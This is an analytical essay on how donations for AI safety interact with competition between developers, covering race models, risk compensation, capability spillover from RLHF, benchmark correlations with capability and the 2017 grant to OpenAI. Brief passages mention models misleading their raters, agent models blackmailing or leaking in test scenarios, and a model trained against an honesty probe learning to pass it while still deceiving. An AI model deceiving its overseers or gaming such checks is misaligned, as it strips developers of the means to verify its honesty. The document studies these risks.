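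A developer that fears disaster less gives up safety more readily under pressure. If the careful developer gets subsidised computing power, its rival reduces safety to stay competitive, and the careful developer's own safety spending may not make up for that. If the rival gets the subsidy, it has less need to reduce safety, and the careful developer won't sacrifice much safety even though it is behind.

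Even when the rival is the better one to subsidise, subsidising it may not do good. In some of the examples, the safest policy when θ is high is to subsidise nobody.

Jensen was surprised by how often the result appeared. In a blog post, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen found that it held even when the careful developer was also better at producing safety. Jensen suggests that the result may arise because a losing developer in this model can still cause a disaster and never drops out. In an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a developer that knows it can't win stops competing. The losing developer's ability to cause a disaster can't be the whole explanation, because the less careful rival was often still the better choice in the version where only the winner can cause one.

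These results are weaker than theorems because the model was too complicated to solve with algebra. Jensen and colleagues instead checked each claim at a limited number of settings and accepted it if it held at all of them. Each developer chooses once and can't respond to the other's choice. The model also assumes that both developers want to win, and a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently. The subsidy is computing power that the developer can use as it likes, whereas a donor who pays for a better safety method raises A. In the summary, Jensen is unenthusiastic about plain subsidies and suggests that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

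### When safety progress encourages restraint

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two equally careful developers who can watch each other and change speed at any time. Each chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (as fast as it can go). Safety, which stands for things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a steady speed g between zero and one.

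There is no danger as long as the leading developer's capability has not gone past the level that safety has reached. Once it has, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate (the hazard) that can rise as the gap widens. A disaster ends both developers' profits for good. Until then, a developer's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. (These are different from the α and β in the previous model.)

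If the hazard is the same at every gap, and each developer responds only to the current levels of capability and safety, there are three cases:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g) × (α − β), two developers that start level with safety cannot sustain restraint.
- If it is between that and (1 − g) × α, either both race or both hold back to the speed of safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
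- If it is above (1 − g) × α, restraint is an equilibrium and racing at full speed all the time is not.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, which favours restraint. When safety advances almost as fast as capability can, a developer loses little growth by waiting for it. A higher hazard also favours restraint, because racing is more likely to destroy the developer's own profits.

So two gifts that both sound like safety work can push developers in opposite directions. One speeds up safety (raises g), and the other makes a given gap between capability and safety less dangerous (lowers the hazard). The table uses invented numbers, with α at 2 and β at 1.

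| | g | Hazard | Cutoffs | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 and 1.0 | race or hold back |
| Gift speeds up safety | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.25 and 0.5 | hold back |
| Gift makes the gap less dangerous | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 and 1.0 | race |

The second gift does harm if the developers would otherwise have held back, because it starts a race that eventually ends in disaster. If they were going to race anyway, it lengthens the average wait for a disaster by half.

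It can be hard to tell which kind of gift a donation to a real project is. Research on getting models to do what their makers intend looks more like a rise in g. Research on limiting the damage from models that nobody can trust, such as Redwood's, looks more like a lower hazard. But good enough containment of an untrustworthy model also raises the level of capability developers can reach safely, so the same project could do both.

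Raising g may also fail to stop a race. In a version of the model where the hazard rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, Fudenberg and Koh found that racing could remain an equilibrium even if safety advanced at close to capability's maximum speed.

### Risk compensation

Risk compensation, or taking bolder steps when each step becomes less dangerous, also happens outside AI. Drivers with seatbelts may drive a little faster, for example, though this usually cancels only part of the benefit. Competition can cancel more of it, because a company that uses safety improvements to move faster may overtake one that doesn't.

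In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager and four colleagues imagined a breakthrough that makes many AI systems much cheaper to align and that every company and government knows about. A few years later, the systems in use could be just as risky as before, because companies used the breakthrough to build more capable systems rather than safer ones. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* summarises the paper.

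The exception is a company already near the highest performance it can practically reach. It cannot turn extra safety into speed, so a safety improvement always reduces its risk. Small improvements may therefore do the most good at careless companies, which are already going as fast as they can, and less at fairly careful ones, which have been holding back. But careless companies might ignore safety research, as the previous section discussed, so the benefit depends on getting them to use it.

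Jensen and colleagues' equations can show how much of a safety gain developers might undo. Suppose two identical developers have α, β, θ and d all at 0.5, with the price of computing power and B both at 1, and A is set so that each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is then 19%. A donor pays for a discovery that doubles A. If neither developer changed its spending, the total risk would fall to 10.2%. But each cuts its safety spending by 30% and raises its performance spending by about 18%, so the total falls only to 12.5%, and about a quarter of the gain is lost.

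Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a similar fraction using a different model. Three developers compete for a commercial prize while AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. At first each developer puts half of its computing power into making AI more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the developers didn't speed up, the risk would fall to 63%. But they raise the share of computing power spent on capabilities to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Over the range of improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Gan took the 75% as an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the fraction cancelled is more informative than the level of risk.

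A safety improvement can raise the total risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two rival states that can wait, deploy a cautious version of a technology, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. In the paper's example, one state is behind and the two are only moderately hostile. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both can refrain from using it. Below about 17%, both use it at every stage. A discovery that lowers the chance from just over 20% to just under 17% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall.

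This reversal happens only when the danger is close to the point where it changes a decision. Modeling Cooperation describes a similar reversal in Trager's other model as highly unlikely in practice, because it depends on restrictive assumptions. A partial loss is much more likely, and it would mean that a safety grant does less good than expected, but not that it does harm.

### How rivals respond to restraint

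The argument in the previous section assumes that when a careful developer slows down, its rivals carry on as before. If they slow down too, the careful developer loses less of its lead and everyone has more time.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a pessimistic conclusion. A misaligned AI would harm the developer that lost the race as much as the one that won, so the danger doesn't affect a developer's choice between going first and going second. Each then races out of fear that the other will win. The developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model share the danger too, but each can also choose to hold back as long as the other does.

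Waiting for a rival to catch up is worthwhile only if the rival responds by holding back too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a developer with a small lead waits in this way. If the rival then holds back, both are safe from that point on. If the rival races whatever happens, the leader earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing from the start, a small loss but enough to make a developer that cares only about profit keep racing.

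Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about one developer acting alone. In their model, presented in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. A donation that makes such a commitment believable, for instance by paying for outside checks, could therefore make the careful firm's rivals safer too.

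Gan found a smaller response. When one of the three developers slows almost to a stop, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Most of that fall comes from the developer that slowed down, since Gan's formula would give a risk of about 61% if the others had not responded. A rule that held all three to the same very slow pace would reduce the risk to 6%. Even a rule that delayed the end of the race by at most 12 months would reduce it to 47%.

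In Gan's model, rivals can also speed up when one developer slows a little. They slow down only if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what each developer keeps if there is no catastrophe. With two developers, any prize is large enough, but with three it has to be worth more than three times what each keeps, and with five, more than fifteen times.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when the industry's total resources are fixed, more firms mean more speed and a higher risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect to be harmed more than helped by reaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). Each reasons that it will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part. More resources for each firm always speed up the race, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether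 the number of firms is above or below that critical level. With few competitors, extra resources can improve safety. A donor who helps start a new developer, even a careful one, adds a competitor, which improves safety only if the developer's care outweighs the extra pressure on the rest.

Restraint also depends on what rivals can see. Fudenberg and Koh considered what happens if a developer can hide its progress until it releases a model. The longer a developer can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build by cheating, and the harder it is for both developers to hold back. They suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, could reveal that progress sooner. This only works if the evaluators can tell others how fast the company is moving. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report made that harder.

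Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on the speed of development. Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains just as much from going faster. The audits could still lower the risk by making developers put more effort into safety.

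### A race between volunteers

All these models assume that developers calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed how people behave, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI.

Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each extra round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and the two split the prize if they were level. But a winner who had played unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything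 earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and neither came true. People played unsafely about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, also did not predict how they played.

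The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions by 338 participants was that people copied their rivals. For someone who was level in the race and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe move were almost twice as high if the rival had just made one. People who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later.

The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. When both players had just played safely, each step ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by roughly a quarter. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, when the analysis accounted for each person's first move, and 0.113 when it did not. For a player who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimates lean slightly towards more risk when ahead. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and a result this close to the limit could easily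 be chance.

Copying matters more for the argument about donations. If developers behave like these volunteers, making one developer safer could lead others to become safer, and a careful developer that started cutting corners could lead others to do the same. But the analysis can't show that one move caused the next. The volunteers also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people act when a mistake would harm everyone.

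### Matching donations to the models

Most safety donations resemble a change in one of these models, but none matches it exactly.

| What the donation pays for | What it changes in the models | Likely effect | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better safety method | raises A or g | lower risk, though developers spend part of the gain on speed | real developers may not all adopt it |
| A way to limit damage from unsafe AI | lowers the hazard | a race does less harm but is more tempting | some of the harm it prevents may not worry developers |
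| Evidence that AI is dangerous | raises d, or lowers a developer's belief about A | more spending on safety | developers may not believe the evidence |
| Evaluators who report on progress | shortens the time that progress stays hidden | restraint is easier to sustain | companies can redact the reports |
| A campaign for a common rule | slows every developer | the largest fall in risk | the campaign may fail, and foreign rivals may not comply |

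The first and third rows help explain why the forum post in the previous section is much more pessimistic than most of these models. Research that makes safeguards cheaper raises A, and a careful developer may speed up in response. The post is mostly about research that shows more safeguards are needed, which is like the developer learning that A is lower than it believed.

Even then, the rival need not become more dangerous. When Jensen raised d for only one developer in the blog post, that developer became safer. The other also became safer, though by less, because it faced less competition. So persuading only the careful developer that disaster would be worse than it thinks may still make a reckless one a little safer. But the example started from two otherwise identical developers, and the careful one still loses ground in the race.

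Risk compensation also requires that developers feared the danger before it was reduced. In all these models, developers lose their profits or their prize if there is a disaster. Suppose a donor pays to protect hospitals against cyberattacks that would never have lost any AI company a customer. Fear of those attacks was not slowing developers down, so they have no reason to speed up when the hospitals become safer.

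The models are least useful for deciding which developer to help. Fudenberg and Koh, Gan, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues all start with developers that are alike, so their results are about the race as a whole. Jensen and colleagues compare a careful developer with a less careful one, but their examples halve a developer's computing costs, which is far more than a typical donor could do for a leading company. Their answers also depend heavily on θ, which nobody has measured for current AI. As evidence that safety might keep up with performance, Jensen and colleagues cited a 2022 study in which language models trained to be helpful and those trained to be harmless improved with size in similar ways. That study tested chatbots, and it provides little evidence about whether safety gets harder to achieve in systems that can do AI research themselves.

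## Safety research that also makes AI more capable

Safety research often improves an AI model's performance as well as its safety, an effect called capability spillover. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product, and a test that exposes a model's weaknesses helps its developer fix them. This effect is missing from the models of the previous section, in which a better safety method raises safety without changing performance.

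A spillover doesn't by itself make a project harmful. What matters is how much safety the project buys for each week by which it brings dangerous AI closer. Let b be the project's cut in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, t the number of weeks by which it speeds up AI, and w the risk that each lost week of preparation adds. The project does net good if

b > w × t

Suppose w is 0.05 points (an invented figure), so that losing a whole year would add 2.6 points of risk. A project that cuts the risk by 0.5 points but speeds up AI by four weeks adds back 0.2 points, so it still lowers the risk by 0.3 points overall. It would do net harm if it cut the risk by only 0.1 points.

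Both b and t include only what the project changed. If a company would have found the same technique a year later, the project brought the safety benefit and the spillover forward by one year. Anyone who defends a project by arguing that its spillover would have happened anyway therefore has to explain why its safety benefit wouldn't have.

### Reporting both effects

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed that safety researchers measure how their methods affect capability as well as safety. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to improve on model A's safety score. Model B scores higher on safety and is no more capable than A, while model C scores higher on both. B is clearly an improvement, but C may not be, because a more capable model avoids more accidents but can also do more damage when it goes wrong or somebody misuses it.

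They recommend testing each new method on both a safety measure and a standard measure of capability, such as accuracy at labelling images. In their demonstration with image classifiers, more accurate classifiers were generally better at noticing unfamiliar inputs, but some methods improved that skill without much change in accuracy. They suggest that cautious researchers aim for methods like these, which improve safety with almost no effect on capability.

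Some researchers object that certain safety problems appear only in more capable models, so somebody has to build those models first. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can be studied without making models more capable, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build stronger models.

However, their test misses one way a method could speed up AI. The method could leave every capability score unchanged but turn a laboratory model into something that millions of people want to use and investors want to fund. The longest argument about spillover is mostly about that effect.

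### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. The main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.

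OpenAI, which had also received a grant from Open Philanthropy, used RLHF to train ChatGPT and released it in November 2022. In early 2023 Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, defended that work against colleagues in AI safety who thought it had done more harm than good. His main opponent was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong.

Christiano argued that solving harder problems depended on this research. In debate, a more ambitious proposal, AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which requires models that can learn from a limited supply of expensive human judgements. In 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought such training was impractical. He expected few of them to work on its deeper flaws, such as models learning to mislead their raters, until someone had made the simple version work.

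He also thought the spillover was small. He believed that imitation worked nearly as well and that companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

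Habryka replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a model that had attracted far less public attention. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited most of that to RLHF. He doubted that others would soon have done the same, because the only other company focused on capability that had built an RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He also recalled researchers telling him that their RLHF work mattered because it might not otherwise happen.

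### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure absurd. He argued that if every event of similar importance had moved that much money, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in AI investment.

Habryka then explained his figure. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He guessed that investment could vary by about half from year to year, and that products accounted for half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of this product-driven variation to reach $10 billion. He thought that was reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years.

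Christiano was willing to accept the figure on such a broad definition of investment. He also pointed out a flaw in his own objection. Independent effects partly cancel, so a hundred events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion typically shift the total by only $100 billion, not $1 trillion.

An extra $10 billion was 2% to 5% of Habryka's total. If investment doubles every year, an increase of that size means reaching each level of spending about one and a half to four weeks early. But progress depends on more than money, and Christiano put the effect of a lasting increase at one to two weeks. Taking everything into account, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

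Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed at general AI three to five times as directly as ordinary AI investment, and he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much fiercer. The last row of the table uses the invented penalty of 0.05 points a week.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | $10 billion is plausible | about $10 billion |
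| Time by which ChatGPT sped up AI | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of that effect | small | at least half |
| Would others have developed RLHF? | yes, once it paid | probably not so soon |
| Added risk from ChatGPT | 0.05 to 0.2 points | 0.4 to 0.8 points |

Christiano and Habryka disagree less about ChatGPT than about RLHF. Christiano credited the product's success mainly to a free, simple chat window and to a public that hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He had seen comparisons that showed only modest differences between two OpenAI models, one trained by imitation and the other with RLHF. Habryka thought imitation gave developers too little control over what a chatbot would say when users provoked it, a problem that had ruined earlier chatbots.

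On Habryka's figures, RLHF's half of the damage is at least 0.2 to 0.4 points. The research would still have done net good if it cut the risk of catastrophe by half a point. Both of them estimated t, but neither estimated the benefit, b.

Christiano conceded that experiments on debate and similar methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Most of the follow-up work that was supposed to justify RLHF therefore had to wait for larger models. Safety researchers could have spent those years on something else and picked up RLHF when companies developed it. This is close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, and it seems to be the best argument that the early work was a mistake.

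The harm done by a lost week is also uncertain. Christiano expects most useful safety research to happen when researchers have models that are nearly dangerous. If so, a speed-up in 2022 mainly shortens the early period, when few people were working on safety, and leaves the later period as long as before. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable models already were, leading to a more abrupt rush of investment later. Both points lower the estimated harm of a lost week. They are less persuasive for laws and treaties, which take years to negotiate however good the models are.

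### Evidence since the dispute

Within weeks, the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release, and Habryka raised his estimate of its effect by half. In February Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and the chatbot became notorious for hostile replies. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as a sign that imitation training could not produce a usable product. Others replied that Microsoft had done the imitation training badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older imitation-trained models did not. The episode is weak evidence for either side because both arguments depend on a guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

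A later paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), gives Christiano some support. It scored models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations designed to reflect which answers people prefer. Some of the best base models, which have had no chat training, beat many chat models, so general capability evidently accounts for a good deal of what makes people prefer an answer. But MT-Bench doesn't test how a chatbot behaves when crowds of users try to make it misbehave, which was the problem Habryka thought RLHF had solved.

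Since late 2024 developers have relied more heavily on reinforcement learning in which software marks the answers, for instance by checking that a program passes its tests. Training on human preferences probably explains less of the recent progress in coding and mathematics than it did of ChatGPT's success. Still, the early RLHF team at OpenAI had to build much of its own machinery for training language models with reinforcement learning. If later training methods grew out of that machinery, the spillover was larger than either man counted in 2023, though it would be very hard to say how much larger.

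### How far safety tests track capability

Donors often judge technical work by whether it improves scores on safety tests, known as benchmarks. If a smarter model automatically gets a better score, the score is a poor guide to whether anyone has made AI safer. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, checked how common this is. They combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, 0 means there is no relationship and −1 means the order is reversed. Higher scores on the safety benchmarks always mean safer.

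| What the benchmark measures | Name | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answering graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
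| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. These tended to test a model's knowledge, while the others tended to test its behaviour, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

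Safetywashing means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Companies may do it for publicity, and researchers may do it to win grants by describing ordinary capability work in the language of safety. A donor who funds such work gets a large gain in capability and hardly any in safety.

However, a high correlation shows that more capable models score better on the benchmark, not that work on the benchmark makes models more capable. A researcher might improve TruthfulQA scores with a method that has no other effect. The correlation is better evidence that donations are wasted, because a problem that shrinks as models improve will probably shrink without a donor's help.

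Scores on newer benchmarks of behaviour depend much less on capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separated honesty (whether a model states what it believes when under pressure to lie) from accuracy. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models resort to harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers human rights, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

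In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, measuring capability with knowledge tests. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models, meaning that the more capable ones tended to behave worse, but this weakened to −0.16 when the panel grew to 40. Donors have reason to be wary of any such correlation based on a couple of dozen models.

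They also found that a model can score well on safety benchmarks without being safe. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 real models on the headline score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can do well.

One of their results suggests that a model's safety depends heavily on its developer's choices, not just on its capability. Among models with similar knowledge scores, the company that made the model accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. The data can't show which choices were responsible.

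### Tests that become training material

A benchmark can also speed up AI directly, because a hard test with clear answers gives every developer a target, whatever the test was written for. GPQA, a set of science questions, was written for research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Three years after its publication, Wang and colleagues used it as one of their two measures of capability.

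The spillover is more direct when software marks the test, because a developer can train a model by running it on the same tasks thousands of times and rewarding each success. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) describes a commercial version made by the start-up Mechanize. Coding agents add features and fix unfamiliar code in a simulated software company. The system marks their work automatically, and developers use it for both training and testing. A donor-funded group that publishes realistic tasks along with the code that marks them gives developers something similar for free.

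Companies can already buy plenty of environments for training and testing agents, so one more free set probably speeds them up very little. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build such environments, with money from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn* that Plato raised $16 million to build simulated workplaces. The risk of speeding companies up is greater for tests of skills that no company is yet training for, such as doing AI research without help. A testing group can reduce this risk by keeping its tasks and marking code private, but this makes its results harder for outsiders to check.

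Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, raises a similar worry, because understanding how a model works could help engineers design a better one. In 2022 the designers of H3, an alternative to the usual architecture for language models, used a pattern-copying task from Anthropic's interpretability research to find out what their design was missing. Safety research did contribute to capabilities work in this case, but it came from a company rather than a charity, and the usual architecture still dominates. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks, so there is no comparable figure for how closely progress in interpretability tracks capability.

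Interpretability tools can also lose their value for safety if developers train on them. Suppose a probe detects from a model's internal activity whether the model is telling the truth. If a developer rewards the model whenever the probe classifies it as honest, the model may learn to get that classification while continuing to deceive. The model then seems more trustworthy and is easier to sell, but the developer has lost a way to check it. A donor can reasonably ask an interpretability group whether it expects companies to use its tools to inspect models or to train them.

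### From Epoch AI to Google

Safety funding can also contribute to capabilities when staff leave a funded organisation to start an AI company. Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks trends in AI, including how much computing power developers use and how capable their models are. Part of its money came from donors concerned about safety, and METR based its estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing on Epoch's capability index. In 2025, Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu launched Mechanize with two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, according to Fortune. Mechanize's long-term aim is to automate all valuable work in the economy.

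One critic quoted by Fortune saw the launch as almost confirming that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into frontier capabilities work. Others on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what Epoch owed its donors. In early 2023, Epoch had been raising money to fund its work until September 2025, so donors who gave for safety reasons may have paid salaries after some staff had changed their views.

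Mechanize was valued at $500 million when it raised $9.1 million in April 2026. By August Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for the company of about 35 people, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that Google had completed the deal by September and that Besiroglu had been working at Google DeepMind since August.

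It is hard to say how much of this Epoch's donors caused. They helped pay for the years in which the founders met, built their reputations and learned what developers needed. The founders might have started a similar company without Epoch, and investors were funding other companies with much the same product. But Google was willing to pay over $40 million per employee, including the licence for the technology, which suggests it didn't think the team was easy to replace.

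A single case is also weak evidence of how often staff leave safety charities for capability work. The same training and contacts help other people move into safety teams or government. A donor would need to know where a group's former staff usually go.

### Spillovers that change who leads

OpenAI published the basic RLHF method, and any developer could use it. Such a spillover reduces preparation time but leaves the lead roughly unchanged, like the shared training method in the first section. A spillover that only one developer can use also changes the lead, which can matter far more.

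In the earlier example, a careful developer and a reckless one start level, with risks of 10% and 30%. If a published discovery saves both of them four weeks, the total risk rises from 20% to 20.2% because of the lost time. If only one developer gets the discovery, its chance of finishing first rises by about 12 percentage points. Before counting the lost time, that raises the total risk to 22.4% if the reckless developer gets it and lowers it to 17.6% if the careful one does. Sharing a discovery privately with a careful developer can therefore do good, if the donor has judged the developer correctly.

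Publishing a discovery can help some developers more than others. If the leader already knows the method, publication helps only its rivals. The effects were also uneven with ChatGPT. The method was public, but OpenAI had the popular product, and its success drew Google and Microsoft further into the race. Habryka worried about these extra competitors as well as the lost weeks, because he considered both companies less careful than the existing leaders. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in their model that more competitors can make a race both faster and riskier.

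The Mechanize deal was partly exclusive. Google was negotiating a non-exclusive licence, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026), so other developers could still use the technology, but the employees who moved to Google can work for only one developer at a time. Google wanted them to help it catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, so whatever Epoch's donors contributed to that team now helps Google compete with those two companies in particular. Whether this raises or lowers the total risk depends on whether Google is more careful than they are.

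## Giving money to a developer because it seems careful

Unlike Epoch AI's donors, the funder that later became Coefficient Giving set out to help a developer. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit about fifteen months old. The funder's staff thought OpenAI's leaders took the dangers of AI seriously, and they wanted a say in what those leaders did. Critics have since cited the grant as a case of safety money making the world more dangerous. Tax filings and testimony from a 2026 court case now make it possible to check some of the claims on each side.

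### What the grant bought

Open Philanthropy (2017), as the funder then called itself, promised OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. The money was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, including building stronger models. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and planned to visit about once a week. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and the funder proposed this broader partnership in response.

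The partnership was the main reason for the grant. The funder saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations in industry that openly aimed to build transformative AI, employed top researchers and were advancing the field. It thought that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. As a board member, Karnofsky could press for alignment research and early policy work. He would also learn how the field worked and get to know its leading researchers.

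The grant page does not discuss whether an extra $30 million might bring dangerous AI closer or intensify competition with DeepMind. It acknowledges that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art, and it describes general support as "likely beneficial on its own". It also discusses whether OpenAI had been wise to favour distributing AI widely. Karnofsky's staff may have weighed these risks privately, since they wrote that explaining their full thinking would be prohibitively difficult.

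Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to the funder and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder believed OpenAI was one of the two leaders largely because its technical advisers thought so, and they were right. The ties are more worrying for the other judgement behind the grant, that OpenAI's leadership shared the funder's values, because it is hard to judge the employer of friends and future in-laws objectively.

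### Hoffman's criticism

Benjamin Ross Hoffman attacked the grant within weeks in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that if OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence, a second strong laboratory would make DeepMind rush, whereas with a comfortable lead it could have stopped to check its work. OpenAI's habit of publishing its results would also help less careful groups to join in. If the research did not lead towards superintelligence, he argued, the grant drew money and Karnofsky's time away from people working on the real problem. The grant was larger than the funder's recent grants to MIRI and three other safety groups put together.

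The complaint about diverted money shows only that OpenAI was like recipient B or C in the first section's example, not that there was net harm. The complaint about competition is more serious. Commenters objected that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had strong AI laboratories before OpenAI existed, and that DeepMind's victory over a Go champion had done more to draw Asian countries into the race. Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind's lead, but pointed out that the funder seemed to have made the same mistake.

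Events since then support Hoffman's argument about competition, because ChatGPT pushed Google and Microsoft to move faster. They give less support to his worry about openness, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 without its source code. But most of his argument is about OpenAI's existence, and OpenAI already existed when it received the grant. The grant contributed to the race only to the extent that it made OpenAI stronger or faster than it would otherwise have been.

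### A third of the budget

Critics have estimated that $10 million a year from the grant would have been roughly a third of OpenAI's expenses in 2017. They relied on one number, the $7.9 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, which was about a quarter of its expenses. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show that the estimate is about right. The last row of the table subtracts $10 million a year from OpenAI's net assets, assuming that the money arrived in equal instalments and that OpenAI would have spent just as much without it.

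| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses | $28.7 million | $51.5 million |
| Contributions | $33.2 million | $49.9 million |
| $10 million as a share of expenses | 35% | 19% |
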